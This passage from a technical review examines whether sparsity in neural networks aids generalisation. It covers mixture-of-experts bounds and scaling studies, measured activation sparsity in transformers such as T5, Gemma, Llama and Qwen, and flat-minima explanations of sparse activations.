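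Suppose each of 100 experts outputs a constant, either 1 or −1, and a fixed router divides 10,000 examples equally among them. Each expert can match the majority sign among its 100 examples, which gives a complexity of about 0.08, as in the first section's example with 100 examples per input. A single constant for all 10,000 examples gives about 0.008. The replacement step therefore understates the complexity by a factor of 10, which is √K for K = 100 experts.

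The error also affects the theorem itself. Suppose there are as many experts as examples, the fixed router assigns them equally likely regions of the input space, and the labels are fair coin flips. The experts can memorise most of the labels, so the training error is about 16 per cent, while the error on new data is 50 per cent. This gap stays at about 34 percentage points as m grows, but the formula falls to zero because a fixed router has d_N = 0. For constant experts with one active at a time, a correct first term is of order √(K/m), so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to K, which agrees with Ghosh and colleagues.

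A larger K also has a benefit, because more experts can represent the target better. *Mixture of Many Zero-Compute Experts* (Dar, 2025) studies this trade-off for experts that each output a constant, with one active per input. As an illustration, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the target is y = x with noise of variance 1, and the experts divide the interval into K equal parts. Approximating the line with K steps adds 1/(12K²) to the expected squared error, and estimating the K constants from m examples adds about K/m. With 6,000 examples, the total is smallest with 10 experts, at 0.0025. With 100 experts it is about 0.017, nearly all of it from estimation.

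### Recovering the individual experts

A model can predict well without its experts matching the ones that generated the data. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, consider data from a true mixture with K experts, each of which adds Gaussian noise of the same known variance to its output. They ask how accurately maximum likelihood recovers the functions of the individual experts. Let Δ be the smallest average distance between the outputs of any two true experts. (The paper uses k for the total and K for the active experts, the reverse of the notation here.)

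For a dense mixture of K experts, the recovery error is at most of order Δ^−(2K−2) × √(log m/m). For top-k routing with at least two active experts, the exponent falls from 2K − 2 to 2k − 2. With K = 8, k = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the Δ factor in the bound is 16,384 for the dense mixture and 4 for the sparse one.

The penalty arises because errors in different experts can cancel out. For example, a mixture of two equally weighted experts with outputs of 0.1 and −0.1 has the same mean and variance as one with outputs of 0.2 and −0.05 weighted at 20 and 80 per cent. With noise of variance 1, the two mixtures are almost impossible to tell apart, although their experts differ. Having more experts active on the same input allows more such cancellation. With only one active expert, no errors can cancel, and the bound for the selected expert has no penalty for small Δ.

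The sparse bound covers each expert only in regions of the input space where it is active and that are common enough. Which fitted expert matches which true one may also differ between regions. Recovering an expert everywhere requires further conditions. Nguyen and colleagues have no matching lower bounds, so the real difference between dense and sparse mixtures could be smaller than the exponents suggest.

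Their result is for a fixed number of experts and concerns how accurately the experts themselves can be recovered, so it doesn't contradict the one by Ghosh and colleagues. The error in the predicted distribution is of order √(log m/m) for any Δ, with or without sparsity, so a smaller recovery exponent isn't evidence that sparse mixtures predict better from the same data.

### Scaling experiments in language models

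Experiments on language models seem to favour sparsity strongly, but the result depends on what the researchers hold fixed. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with the same compute, while *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Both define sparsity as the share of inactive experts, 1 − k/K.

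| Study | Held fixed | What else changes as sparsity rises | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Compute | Best total size and number of tokens rise | Falls |
| Abnar and colleagues | Compute and total size | Active parameters fall, tokens rise | Lowest at an intermediate sparsity, unless the model is large |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Data, width and k | Total size rises | Falls |
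| Nakamura and colleagues | Data, width and K | Active parameters fall | Rises |

Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. With a budget of 10²⁰ operations, a model with 500 million active parameters can train on 33 billion tokens, and one with 250 million can train on 67 billion. At fixed compute, the sparser model therefore often trains on more data. Abnar and colleagues give this as one reason for its lower loss, and its larger total parameter count as another. Across all the budgets they tried, loss kept falling as sparsity approached 1, provided total size could grow. With total size fixed, the best sparsity rose with model size and fell with the compute budget.

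*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) repeated the analysis with new training runs. At all five compute budgets, higher sparsity raised the best total number of parameters, lowered the best number of active parameters and reduced the loss. The gain at fixed compute is thus well established, but it doesn't show that a sparse model learns more from each token.

Nakamura and colleagues came closer to testing that, using models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active. All models were trained on the same tokens, and adding experts while keeping the number of active experts and the width constant lowered both training and validation loss. This is possible under the theory if the better fit outweighs the extra estimation error. But adding experts raises sparsity and total size together. With total size and data fixed, making a model sparser means activating fewer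 experts, and models with fewer active parameters had higher loss. That agrees with the conclusion that sparsity reduces the compute needed rather than the number of examples.

### Tasks on which more sparsity stops helping

Lower pretraining loss didn't always lead to better results on specific tasks. Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts kept improving performance on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school mathematics problems, the loss on correct answers fell and then rose as they added experts. Models with more active parameters reached a lower minimum loss. Among models with many active parameters, denser ones did better than sparser ones on the mathematics problems.

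Mathematical performance peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, including inactive ones. With 125 billion tokens, this ratio implies a model of roughly 6 billion parameters. At a width of 1,024, the experts' weights reach this total at about 64 experts, while a model with 256 experts has only about 5 tokens per parameter. This pattern would fit a shortage of data for each expert. However, changing the learning rate or the initial weights produced similar gaps between pretraining loss and mathematical performance, so these gaps aren't specific to sparsity.

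Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation when answering removed the disadvantage of the sparsest models. Abnar and colleagues had been more optimistic about extra computation. At equal pretraining loss, their sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, and they suggested this was because sparser models do less computation per token. In their tests, writing out reasoning steps helped mixtures more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Dar summarises a theoretical result by Jelassi and colleagues that also shows a difference between tasks: in a one-layer transformer with one active expert, adding experts helps with memorisation but not with reasoning.

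Combining familiar rules in new ways may also require more active experts. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with eight experts per layer on symbolic puzzles and tested them on held-out combinations of rules. Activating a single expert gave the worst accuracy at every level of difficulty. For puzzles that combined four or more rules, the best number of active experts grew roughly with the number of rules.

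They also varied k in Mixtral, a language model already trained with two of its eight experts active, and had it write texts that combined several language skills. With four skills, the default setting scored zero, while using four or five active experts earned full marks at a rate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. One success in five attempts would give the same figures, so the puzzle experiments are much stronger evidence.

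## How sparse the activations of trained language models are

Unlike the number of experts a router activates, k is not fixed in advance in an ordinary transformer layer, so researchers have to count how many units respond to each token (a word or word fragment). This is simple in transformers with ReLU units, because inactive units output exactly zero, and the count is often very low. Most recent language models use units that almost never output zero, so their measured sparsity depends on how many small outputs a researcher can drop before performance suffers.

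### ReLU transformers become sparse without a penalty

The early evidence comes from *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023), which counted nonzero hidden outputs in the feed-forward layers of T5, a language model from Google, and ViT, an image classifier. In the versions it mainly studied, each of these layers has 3,072 hidden units. Before training, about 50 per cent of T5-Base's hidden outputs were nonzero, as expected with random weights. After training, the average across layers was 2.7 per cent, or about 83 units per token, with a range from 1.1 per cent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 per cent in the densest. The average for trained ViT was 6.3 per cent.

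The training objective did not reward sparsity. Activations were almost equally sparse on training and evaluation data, and they were denser in the first and last few layers than in the middle layers.

Larger models had smaller shares of nonzero units. In a 32-layer T5, fewer than 1 per cent of units were nonzero in many middle layers, which was not true of any layer in the shallower models. Widening the layers lowered the share of active units but raised their number. Both s and k therefore grow with width, so the complexity bound √(sk/m) grows too, even though the wider layer looks sparser.

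Every unit in T5's first layer was active at least occasionally over 409,600 tokens, so dead units did not explain the sparsity. About 93.5 per cent of the units were active for fewer than one token in ten.

Three controls on ViT tested whether the sparsity came from the data:

- With random labels on real images, every layer still had fewer than 10 per cent of its outputs nonzero.
- With random pixels in place of the images, every layer again stayed below 10 per cent.
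- With an endless supply of random images and random labels, so that the model never saw an example twice, some middle layers rose to between 10 and 20 per cent.

All of these figures are far below the 50 per cent at the start of training. The first control is evidence that a network can become sparse without generalising at all, since entirely random labels leave nothing to learn that would carry over to new images.

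Li, You and colleagues suspect that the early steps of training are responsible. Write the hidden outputs as aⱼ and the output weights of each unit as a vector uⱼ, so that the squared loss for a target y is ½‖Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ − y‖². Its derivative with respect to an active unit's output aᵢ is

⟨uᵢ, Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ − y⟩

At the start of training, the output weights are random with mean zero, uncorrelated with one another and independent of the target. Every term except one then averages to zero, which leaves aᵢ times the average of ‖uᵢ‖². This is positive, so gradient descent tends to push active units towards zero whatever the labels are. The argument covers only this stage, since the output weights soon come to depend on the labels. In the experiments, the share of nonzero outputs kept falling for some time after that, then levelled off.

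### Units used by one token and by a whole batch

A layer that activates few units per token could use the same few each time. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, checked this in a six-layer language model with 32,768 hidden units per layer. They measured the average number of units active per token and the number active on at least one token in a batch of 8,192. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

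| Layer | Active per token | Active in the batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 33 |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 32 |

The last two layers come closest to the networks in the theorems, because nearly all their units are used, but only a few are active on any one token. The first layer's s/k is 24 based only on the share of units active per token, but most of its units never activate, and excluding them lowers the ratio to about 3.

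Those silent units seem to have been useless, not just rarely active. At training step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every unit that had been inactive throughout one batch, about 30 per cent of the total, and found no statistical difference in the accuracy the model later reached. Switching off the same share of units at random made performance collapse. T5's first layer had no such silent units, so the same share of active units per token can mean quite different things in two models.

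### Gated units and outputs close to zero

The language models that followed mostly replaced ReLU layers with gated ones. The most common design, SwiGLU, gives each unit two weight vectors, wⱼ and vⱼ. The layer's output is

Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ, where aⱼ = ⟨vⱼ, x⟩ × SiLU(⟨wⱼ, x⟩) and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The SiLU factor is the gate, ⟨vⱼ, x⟩ is the up-projection, and their product aⱼ is the intermediate value. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use this design. Google's Gemma models replace SiLU with GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

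Neither function is zero over a whole range of inputs. SiLU returns −0.27 at z = −1, −0.033 at −5 and −0.0005 at −10, where ReLU would return zero. An intermediate value is exactly zero only if one of its two weighted sums is exactly zero, which, apart from rounding, almost never happens with real-valued inputs. So k equals s if only exact zeros count as inactive. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the natural sparsity of earlier transformers as largely absent from models with gated units of this kind.

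A small gate doesn't guarantee a small output. If the gate is −0.033 and the up-projection is 30, the intermediate value is about −1. Methods that drop units according to the gate alone will sometimes discard units like this one.

### Critical sparsity

Because there are no zeros to count, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, set some entries to zero and observe the effect. Their top-p rule keeps the fewest entries of a vector whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total, and sets the others to zero. For example, the absolute values in the vector (5, −3, 1, 0.6, 0.4) add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps the first two entries and sets the other three to zero, so the sparsity is 60 per cent.

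They applied the same p in every layer, tried a range of values, and recorded the average sparsity and the accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy. The table gives the results for pretrained models when the rule acts on the intermediate values, on the gates, or on the layer's input vector.

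| Model | Hidden units s | Intermediate | Gate | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 42.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 25.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
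| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 17.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 25.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 39.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 54.1% |

The intermediate values tolerate the most pruning in every model. They are also the closest counterpart of a ReLU unit's output, because each one multiplies a fixed output vector. In most of the models, the gates tolerate no more pruning than the input vector, even though the input has not passed through an activation function that would shrink its entries.

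Tolerance rises with model size steadily in Gemma 3 and slightly in Llama. The trend is uneven in Qwen 2.5, where the 3B model tolerates more than the 7B and 32B models. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Qwen's widths don't grow in step with its parameter counts. In Gemma and Llama, they also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations fill. Effective rank fell as a share of layer width as models grew, so larger models seem to have more redundancy to prune.

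Further training changes these figures even when the architecture stays the same. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the intermediate value from 74.1 to 84.1 per cent in Gemma 3 27B and from 51.9 to 62.0 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 71.2 to 59.8 per cent in Qwen 2.5 3B. Critical sparsity also varied widely between benchmarks. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their averages as lower bounds because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more activations.

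This tolerance remains when a model routes each token to only some of its experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates 8 of 128 experts per token, and its experts had critical sparsities comparable to those of ordinary models.

### Keeping the largest 30 per cent

A newer measurement, based on perplexity, gives a similar result. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so lower is better. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed every intermediate value exactly, kept the largest 30 per cent for each token and dropped the others. Perplexity rose by less than 3 per cent for most of their models.

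The distribution of the values explains much of this. In Qwen3-8B it has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, much like a Laplace distribution. For an exact Laplace distribution, the share of the total squared size that remains after dropping a share q of the values is

½(1 − q)(a² + 2a + 2), where a = −log(1 − q)

At q = 0.7 the remaining share is about 88 per cent. The layer's inputs look more Gaussian, and for a Gaussian distribution the share would be only 78 per cent. This fits the table, which shows a lower tolerance for pruning inputs.

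Finding exactly which values are largest would take most of the computation that pruning is meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues' method, Prox, instead estimates the ranking from a compressed copy of the weights and then computes only the selected units. When it cut the feed-forward computation by 40 per cent, the average score on six benchmarks barely changed for Qwen3-14B (77.9 to 77.6) or Qwen3-4B (71.1 to 70.8). When it cut 70 per cent, the scores fell to 74.8 for Qwen3-14B and 58.7 for Qwen3-4B. Some of that loss comes from errors in the estimated ranking, so pruning with an exact ranking would lower the scores less.

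### Released models with sparsity built in

A few recent models are designed to make some activations exactly zero. The Spark Transformer scores its units using part of the input vector, then computes a threshold for each token, equal to the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It subtracts this threshold from the scores and sets negative results to zero, much like a ReLU layer whose bias adapts to the input. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the multiple determines the number of active units. The tested version follows the training recipe of Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 1,106 active units out of 13,824, or 8 per cent. The measured share stayed close to this target throughout training, and benchmark results were close to those of Gemma 2 2B.

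Google's Gemma 3n also sparsifies its activations, and Szatkowski and colleagues cite the Spark Transformer as the source of the idea. The configuration on the *Gemma3n E4B* page of the Gemma documentation sets 95 per cent sparsity for the first 10 of the model's 35 layers and none for the others.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models restore exact zeros more simply, by using squared ReLU, which squares positive values and sets negative ones to zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7 per cent of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H 8B were zero. In a smaller language model, the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training, so the old finding about ReLU transformers still holds for current ones.

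Some models combine both kinds of sparsity. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that uses squared ReLU inside a mixture of experts, with 2 shared experts and 6 of 128 routed experts active per token. If those experts were as sparse as Nemotron-H's layers, about 0.3 per cent of the routed units would be nonzero on a given token. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA (2026) reports 22 of 512 experts active in each layer of its largest model. A penalty during training can increase sparsity further, to an average of fewer than 30 nonzero units per layer in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026).

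### Reading s and k off a real layer

Critical sparsity gives a rough value for the k that the theorems require. Gemma 3 27B has s = 21,504 hidden units in each feed-forward layer and keeps 25.9 per cent of the intermediate values at its critical sparsity, so k is about 5,565 and s/k is about 3.9. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* gives the same width for the newer Gemma 4 31B, but that model's k would have to be measured separately.

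| Model | s | k | s/k | Source of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 3,072 | 83 | 37 | Average count of nonzero outputs |
| Spark Transformer | 13,824 | 1,106 | 12.5 | Design target |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 21,504 | 3,430 | 6.3 | Critical sparsity |
| Gemma 3 27B, pretrained | 21,504 | 5,565 | 3.9 | Critical sparsity |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 27,648 | 9,494 | 2.9 | Critical sparsity |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 6,897 | 2.1 | Critical sparsity |

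The worked examples in earlier sections used s/k = 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if the pretrained Gemma layer met every assumption of the dimension-free bound, it would need 3.9 times fewer examples than a dense layer with the same weight limits. It would need 3.9 times as many as the dense layer if both had to produce outputs in the same range.

The logarithms alone remove the first advantage. Even with the constant set to 1, the sparse formula is smaller than the dense one only if s/k exceeds log³(2m), which is about 22,700 for a trillion examples. The layer has only 21,504 units, so even k = 1 would not be small enough.

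The older results are no more useful here. The Gemma layer is four times as wide as its input, so the original bound of Awasthi and colleagues would be smaller than the dense bound only if at most three units were active. Their algorithm for Boolean inputs has k⁸ in its exponent, which is about 10³⁰ for k = 5,565.

### Where the layer departs from the assumptions

These calculations assume a sparsity guarantee that the measurements don't support. The theorems require at most k active units on every possible input, but all the figures above except the Spark target are averages. Liu and colleagues measured how much sparsity varied between tokens when Prox applied a fixed threshold. In a typical layer, one token in ten kept more than 36 per cent of the units, and one in ten kept fewer than 19 per cent. Nemotron-H seems steadier, as the lowest of 256 batch averages was 91.8 per cent zeros, but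 a batch average hides differences between tokens.

The spread also appears to be useful. Liu and colleagues compared the fixed threshold with a rule that keeps the same number of units, k, for every token. At equal average computation, the threshold scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. Using the same k for every input therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, at least in models trained without that limit.

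ReLU layers without biases, such as those that Li, You and colleagues describe, can't be sparsely activated for every input, because reversing an input's sign switches on the units that were inactive. If an input to T5-Base activates 83 of 3,072 units, its negative activates the other 2,989, except any whose weighted sum is exactly zero. The sparsity must therefore come from the particular vectors that reach the layer.

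Stacking layers creates a problem for the theory, because the inputs to each layer after the first depend on the weights of earlier layers, which depend on the training data. The dimension-free bound assumes that the set of possible inputs is fixed before the data are drawn, and only the first layer of a network could satisfy that. Muthukumar and Sulam's PAC-Bayes analysis handles several layers, but only fully connected ReLU ones.

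None of these theorems covers attention, which makes the vector that a feed-forward layer receives for one token depend on other tokens in the text. Attention also has its own trained weights, which a bound on the feed-forward layer leaves out. The examples also aren't independent, since neighbouring tokens come from the same document.

In a gated model, the units dropped to make it sparse still contribute to the full model's output. Under the Laplace approximation, the smallest 70 per cent of intermediate values account for 12 per cent of the sum of squares but about a third of the sum of absolute values. One could try to adapt the theory by allowing an approximation error. If every network in a class is within ε of a network in a sparse class on every input, the first class's Rademacher complexity is at most ε higher, because each prediction differs by at most ε. The error guarantee in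 the first section then grows by 4ε. For a loss between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 adds 0.2 to the guarantee, however much data is used.

This repair fails too, because the pruned network isn't in the class the theorem covers. The Boolean proof requires each unit to be linear while it is active, and a gated unit isn't, because it multiplies two functions of the input. The top-p rule also keeps or drops a unit depending on the sizes of all the others, whereas a ReLU unit is on or off for a given input according to its own weights.

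### Tolerance to pruning and sparsity in the learned function

Critical sparsity measures how much of a layer one can remove without changing the benchmark results. This differs from having few active units. Suppose a layer has 100 identical units, all active on every input, and the model answers yes or no according to the sign of their sum. Removing 99 of them never changes the answer, so the critical sparsity is 99 per cent, yet the layer is completely dense. Its width also adds nothing to the set of answers the model can give.

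The converse does hold, because dropping an output that is exactly zero changes nothing. The share of a ReLU layer's outputs that can be dropped is therefore at least the share that are exactly zero.

Benchmarks that only check which answer a model ranks first can also miss large changes in the function the model computes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and pruning reduces the right answer's lead in log-probability from 2 to 0.5. The right answer's probability falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but the model still ranks it first, so accuracy stays the same.

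Gemma 3 12B shows such an effect. When Liu and colleagues cut its feed-forward computation by 40 per cent with Prox, its average benchmark score fell from 77.9 to 77.6, which is within the 99 per cent limit. But its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 36, an increase in average loss from about 2.0 to 3.6 per token. Dropping the units hardly affected accuracy but made the model much worse at predicting text, which is the task that pretraining optimises. For most of the other models in the test, perplexity rose by only a few per cent with the same cut, so their small intermediate values do add little to the function. However, the k in the table for Gemma 3 27B is based on accuracy alone, and could be much larger under a limit based on prediction loss.

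## Whether sparsity causes better generalisation or accompanies it

Measuring how sparse a trained model is does not show whether it would generalise worse if it were denser. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) estimates a network's generalisation gap from two measures of sparsity. Across 80 trained image classifiers, the estimated and true gaps had a correlation of 0.979. But the networks differed in momentum, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, and any of these could affect both sparsity and the gap.

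Sparsity can also increase when there is less to learn. ViT's activations became sparser as Li, You and colleagues replaced more of its training labels with random ones, up to 70 per cent. Theorists have traced sparsity to the early training steps discussed in the previous section, to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and to the flat minima that this noise favours.

### From flat minima to inactive units

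A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. One measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace. If σ is 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.05 for a trace of 1,000 and 0.005 for a trace of 100. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima.

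Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that sparsity follows from the tendency of training to reach flat minima. A small change in an early layer's weights slightly changes the input to later layers. At a flat minimum, this barely raises the loss, so the later layers must be insensitive to such changes. Inactive ReLU units help because they do not pass small changes on.

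The formal argument starts from the cross-entropy loss, −log f, where f is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Differentiating twice and averaging over the training examples gives

trace of the Hessian = average of ‖∇loss‖² − average of tr(∇²f)/f

If the model's probabilities match the true label probabilities, the last term is zero, because probabilities add up to 1 and the second derivatives of a constant are zero. For a well-trained model, the trace is therefore close to the average squared length of the gradient on a single example.

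The next step is to find how much of that gradient comes from each hidden unit. Let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to unit j's output. The gradient for the unit's weight vector wⱼ is gⱼx if the unit is active on input x and zero if it isn't. The layer's hidden weights therefore contribute

‖x‖² Σⱼ gⱼ², with the sum over active units only

to the squared gradient. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector entering the layer, fixes ‖x‖² at n if it has no trainable scale factors. Keeping the trace small then requires either few active units or small values of gⱼ. Peng, Qi and colleagues consider the second option unlikely, since the weights of transformers tend to grow during training and larger weights tend to produce larger gradients.

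Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turn this into an equality. They add the average of tr(∇²f)/f to the trace and call the result augmented flatness, written F here. Despite the name, a larger F means a sharper minimum. For the hidden weights of a ReLU layer,

average number of active units = F / (average of ‖x‖²gⱼ² over active units)

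where the average in the denominator runs over all pairs of a training example and a unit active on it.

Transformers complicate the argument because all tokens in a text share the same weights, so their gradients can cancel. If two tokens contribute equal and opposite gradients, F is zero even though units are active on both. The 2023 paper therefore has only a weak bound for ordinary transformers and a stronger one for training that adds separate weight noise for each token. The 2026 paper proves the equality for the flatness of an imaginary network in which each token has its own copy of the weights.

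### Sharpness rises as activity falls

The equality holds for any weights at which the loss is smooth enough, including the random weights at the start of training, so it can't by itself explain why a network becomes sparse. Peng, Zhang and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio while training ViT-Base with ReLU units on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K.

F increased during training, but the denominator increased faster. For example, if F grows fourfold and the denominator 32-fold, the number of active units falls from 1,536 to 192. By this measure, the hidden weights became sharper as the activations became sparser, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which growing flatness switches units off. Peng, Zhang and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for how the two quantities behave.

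They conjecture that if ordinary training has already reduced the other factors in F as far as it can, F can be reduced further only by increasing sparsity. The equality is also compatible with the reverse causal direction, where sparsity makes a minimum flatter because inactive units contribute nothing to F.

Another of their experiments better supports the idea that training favours insensitive units. They replaced ViT's activation function with several that have a flat stretch where the output is constant but not zero. After training on CIFAR-10, at least 70 per cent of the derivatives were zero in most of the deep layers, while at least 70 per cent of the outputs in most layers were non-zero. Units had settled where small changes in their input make no difference to their output, which in a ReLU network is also where the output is zero.

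### Sparser on training data than on new data

Peng, Zhang and colleagues also used the equality to make transformers sparser. They kept the scale factors in layer normalisation at 1 or above, which makes ‖x‖² larger. They gave each token position its own trainable bias before the layer to make the gradient noise more varied. Finally, they replaced ReLU with a function whose slope increases with its input. The table compares standard and modified models, each trained once.

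| Model and data | Active units, training | Active units, test | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | 10.4% → 4.6% | 8.7% → 5.5% | Accuracy 77.35% → 76.77% |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet-1K | 5.6% → 4.0% | 5.7% → 4.1% | Accuracy 79.75% → 79.82% |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 4.9% → 2.0% | 3.9% → 1.8% | Accuracy 54.81% → 54.60% |
| ViT-Base, part of LAION-400M | 9.0% → 7.3% | 9.2% → 7.5% | Loss 0.984 → 1.067 |
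| T5-Base, part of C4 | 30.2% → 15.3% | 29.9% → 18.0% | Loss 4.88 → 4.78 |

Greater sparsity did not improve generalisation in the image models. Three of the four did slightly worse, and the fourth was practically unchanged. T5's loss improved, but Peng, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra flexibility of the new biases and activation function.

They also report that the modified models' sparsity overfit, meaning that activations were sparser on training data than on new data, while standard models did not have this problem. For the modified T5, the table's figures correspond to about 470 of 3,072 units active per token in training and 553 in testing. These numbers don't measure the gap exactly, because the training figure is an average over all training steps and the test figure comes from the last evaluation. That may be why the modified ViT-Large looks sparser on test data.

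Such a gap matters because most of the theorems in earlier sections need the limit on k to hold for new inputs. Peng, Zhang and colleagues suggest bounding it with information theory. If I is the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights, and m is the number of training examples, the expected gap in the share of active units is at most √(I/(2m)). For ImageNet-1K's 1.3 million images, guaranteeing an expected gap below 0.9 percentage points would require I to be under about 300 bits, which is very little for a model with millions of weights. Fixing k by design is more practical. In the Spark Transformer, You and colleagues found comparable sparsity in training and evaluation.

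### Large steps and sparse features

The size of the training steps can affect both sparsity and test error. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) studied schedules that begin with large steps and later reduce them. During the large-step phase, the training loss stops falling because the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. A longer large-step phase still leads to lower test error.

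Andriushchenko and colleagues base their explanation on the noise in each training step, which is proportional to the remaining error. Large steps keep the error, and therefore the noise, from dying away. The noise in each weight is also proportional to how strongly the network's outputs depend on that weight, and noise that scales with a quantity tends to shrink it. For example, a number that is repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance keeps the same average, but its typical value falls by a quarter every two steps. In a ReLU network, outputs depend less on a unit's weights when the unit is active on fewer training examples, so the noise should push units towards being rarely active. This is a conjecture for general networks, and the supporting theory covers only a much simpler linear model.

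They tested it on DenseNets, a type of image classifier, with no explicit penalty in the basic version. In a late layer, the share of distinct active units was typically 50 to 60 per cent with small steps and 10 to 20 per cent with larger ones. Test error on CIFAR-100 was about 60 per cent with small steps and 35 per cent with large ones. The share of distinct active units counts highly correlated units as one, so it can fall when units duplicate each other as well as when fewer are active.

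Andriushchenko and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the sparsity and the lower error are causally related on natural data. Their results suggest another explanation. With small steps, the early and middle layers stayed very close to their random starting weights, so those networks may have done badly because they had learned hardly any features.

### The dispute over flatness

If flat minima don't explain good generalisation, a link between sparsity and flatness is little evidence that sparsity helps. Peng, Zhang and colleagues write that flat minima often generalise better. Andriushchenko and colleagues are more doubtful. They cite Dinh and colleagues (2017), who disputed what the right measure of flatness is, and Kaur and colleagues (2022), who found that gradient descent on the full dataset with large steps can reach flat minima that generalise poorly.

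Rescaling a ReLU layer reproduces the measurement problem, because it can change F greatly without changing sparsity or generalisation. Suppose we divide the layer's hidden weights and biases by 10 and multiply its output weights by 10. The predictions stay the same, and so do the units active on each input. But the gradients for the hidden weights become 10 times as large, so F becomes 100 times as large. The denominator of the ratio grows by the same factor, so the equality still gives the right number of active units.

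### A vision transformer limited to 128 active units

Experiments that force activations to be sparse give better evidence about cause. Li, You and colleagues built transformers that keep only the k largest outputs in each feed-forward layer and set the rest to zero, during both training and inference. The table compares a standard ViT with one limited to k = 128 of 3,072 units (4.2 per cent), both trained on ImageNet-1k with the same settings.

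| Test | Standard ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean data | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy, 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy, 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy, Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise in test images | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy, shot noise in test images | 38.56% | 40.68% |
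| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The limit made no difference to accuracy on clean data. The gains of 2 to 3 percentage points on noisy images show improved robustness, since the test images differ systematically from the training images.

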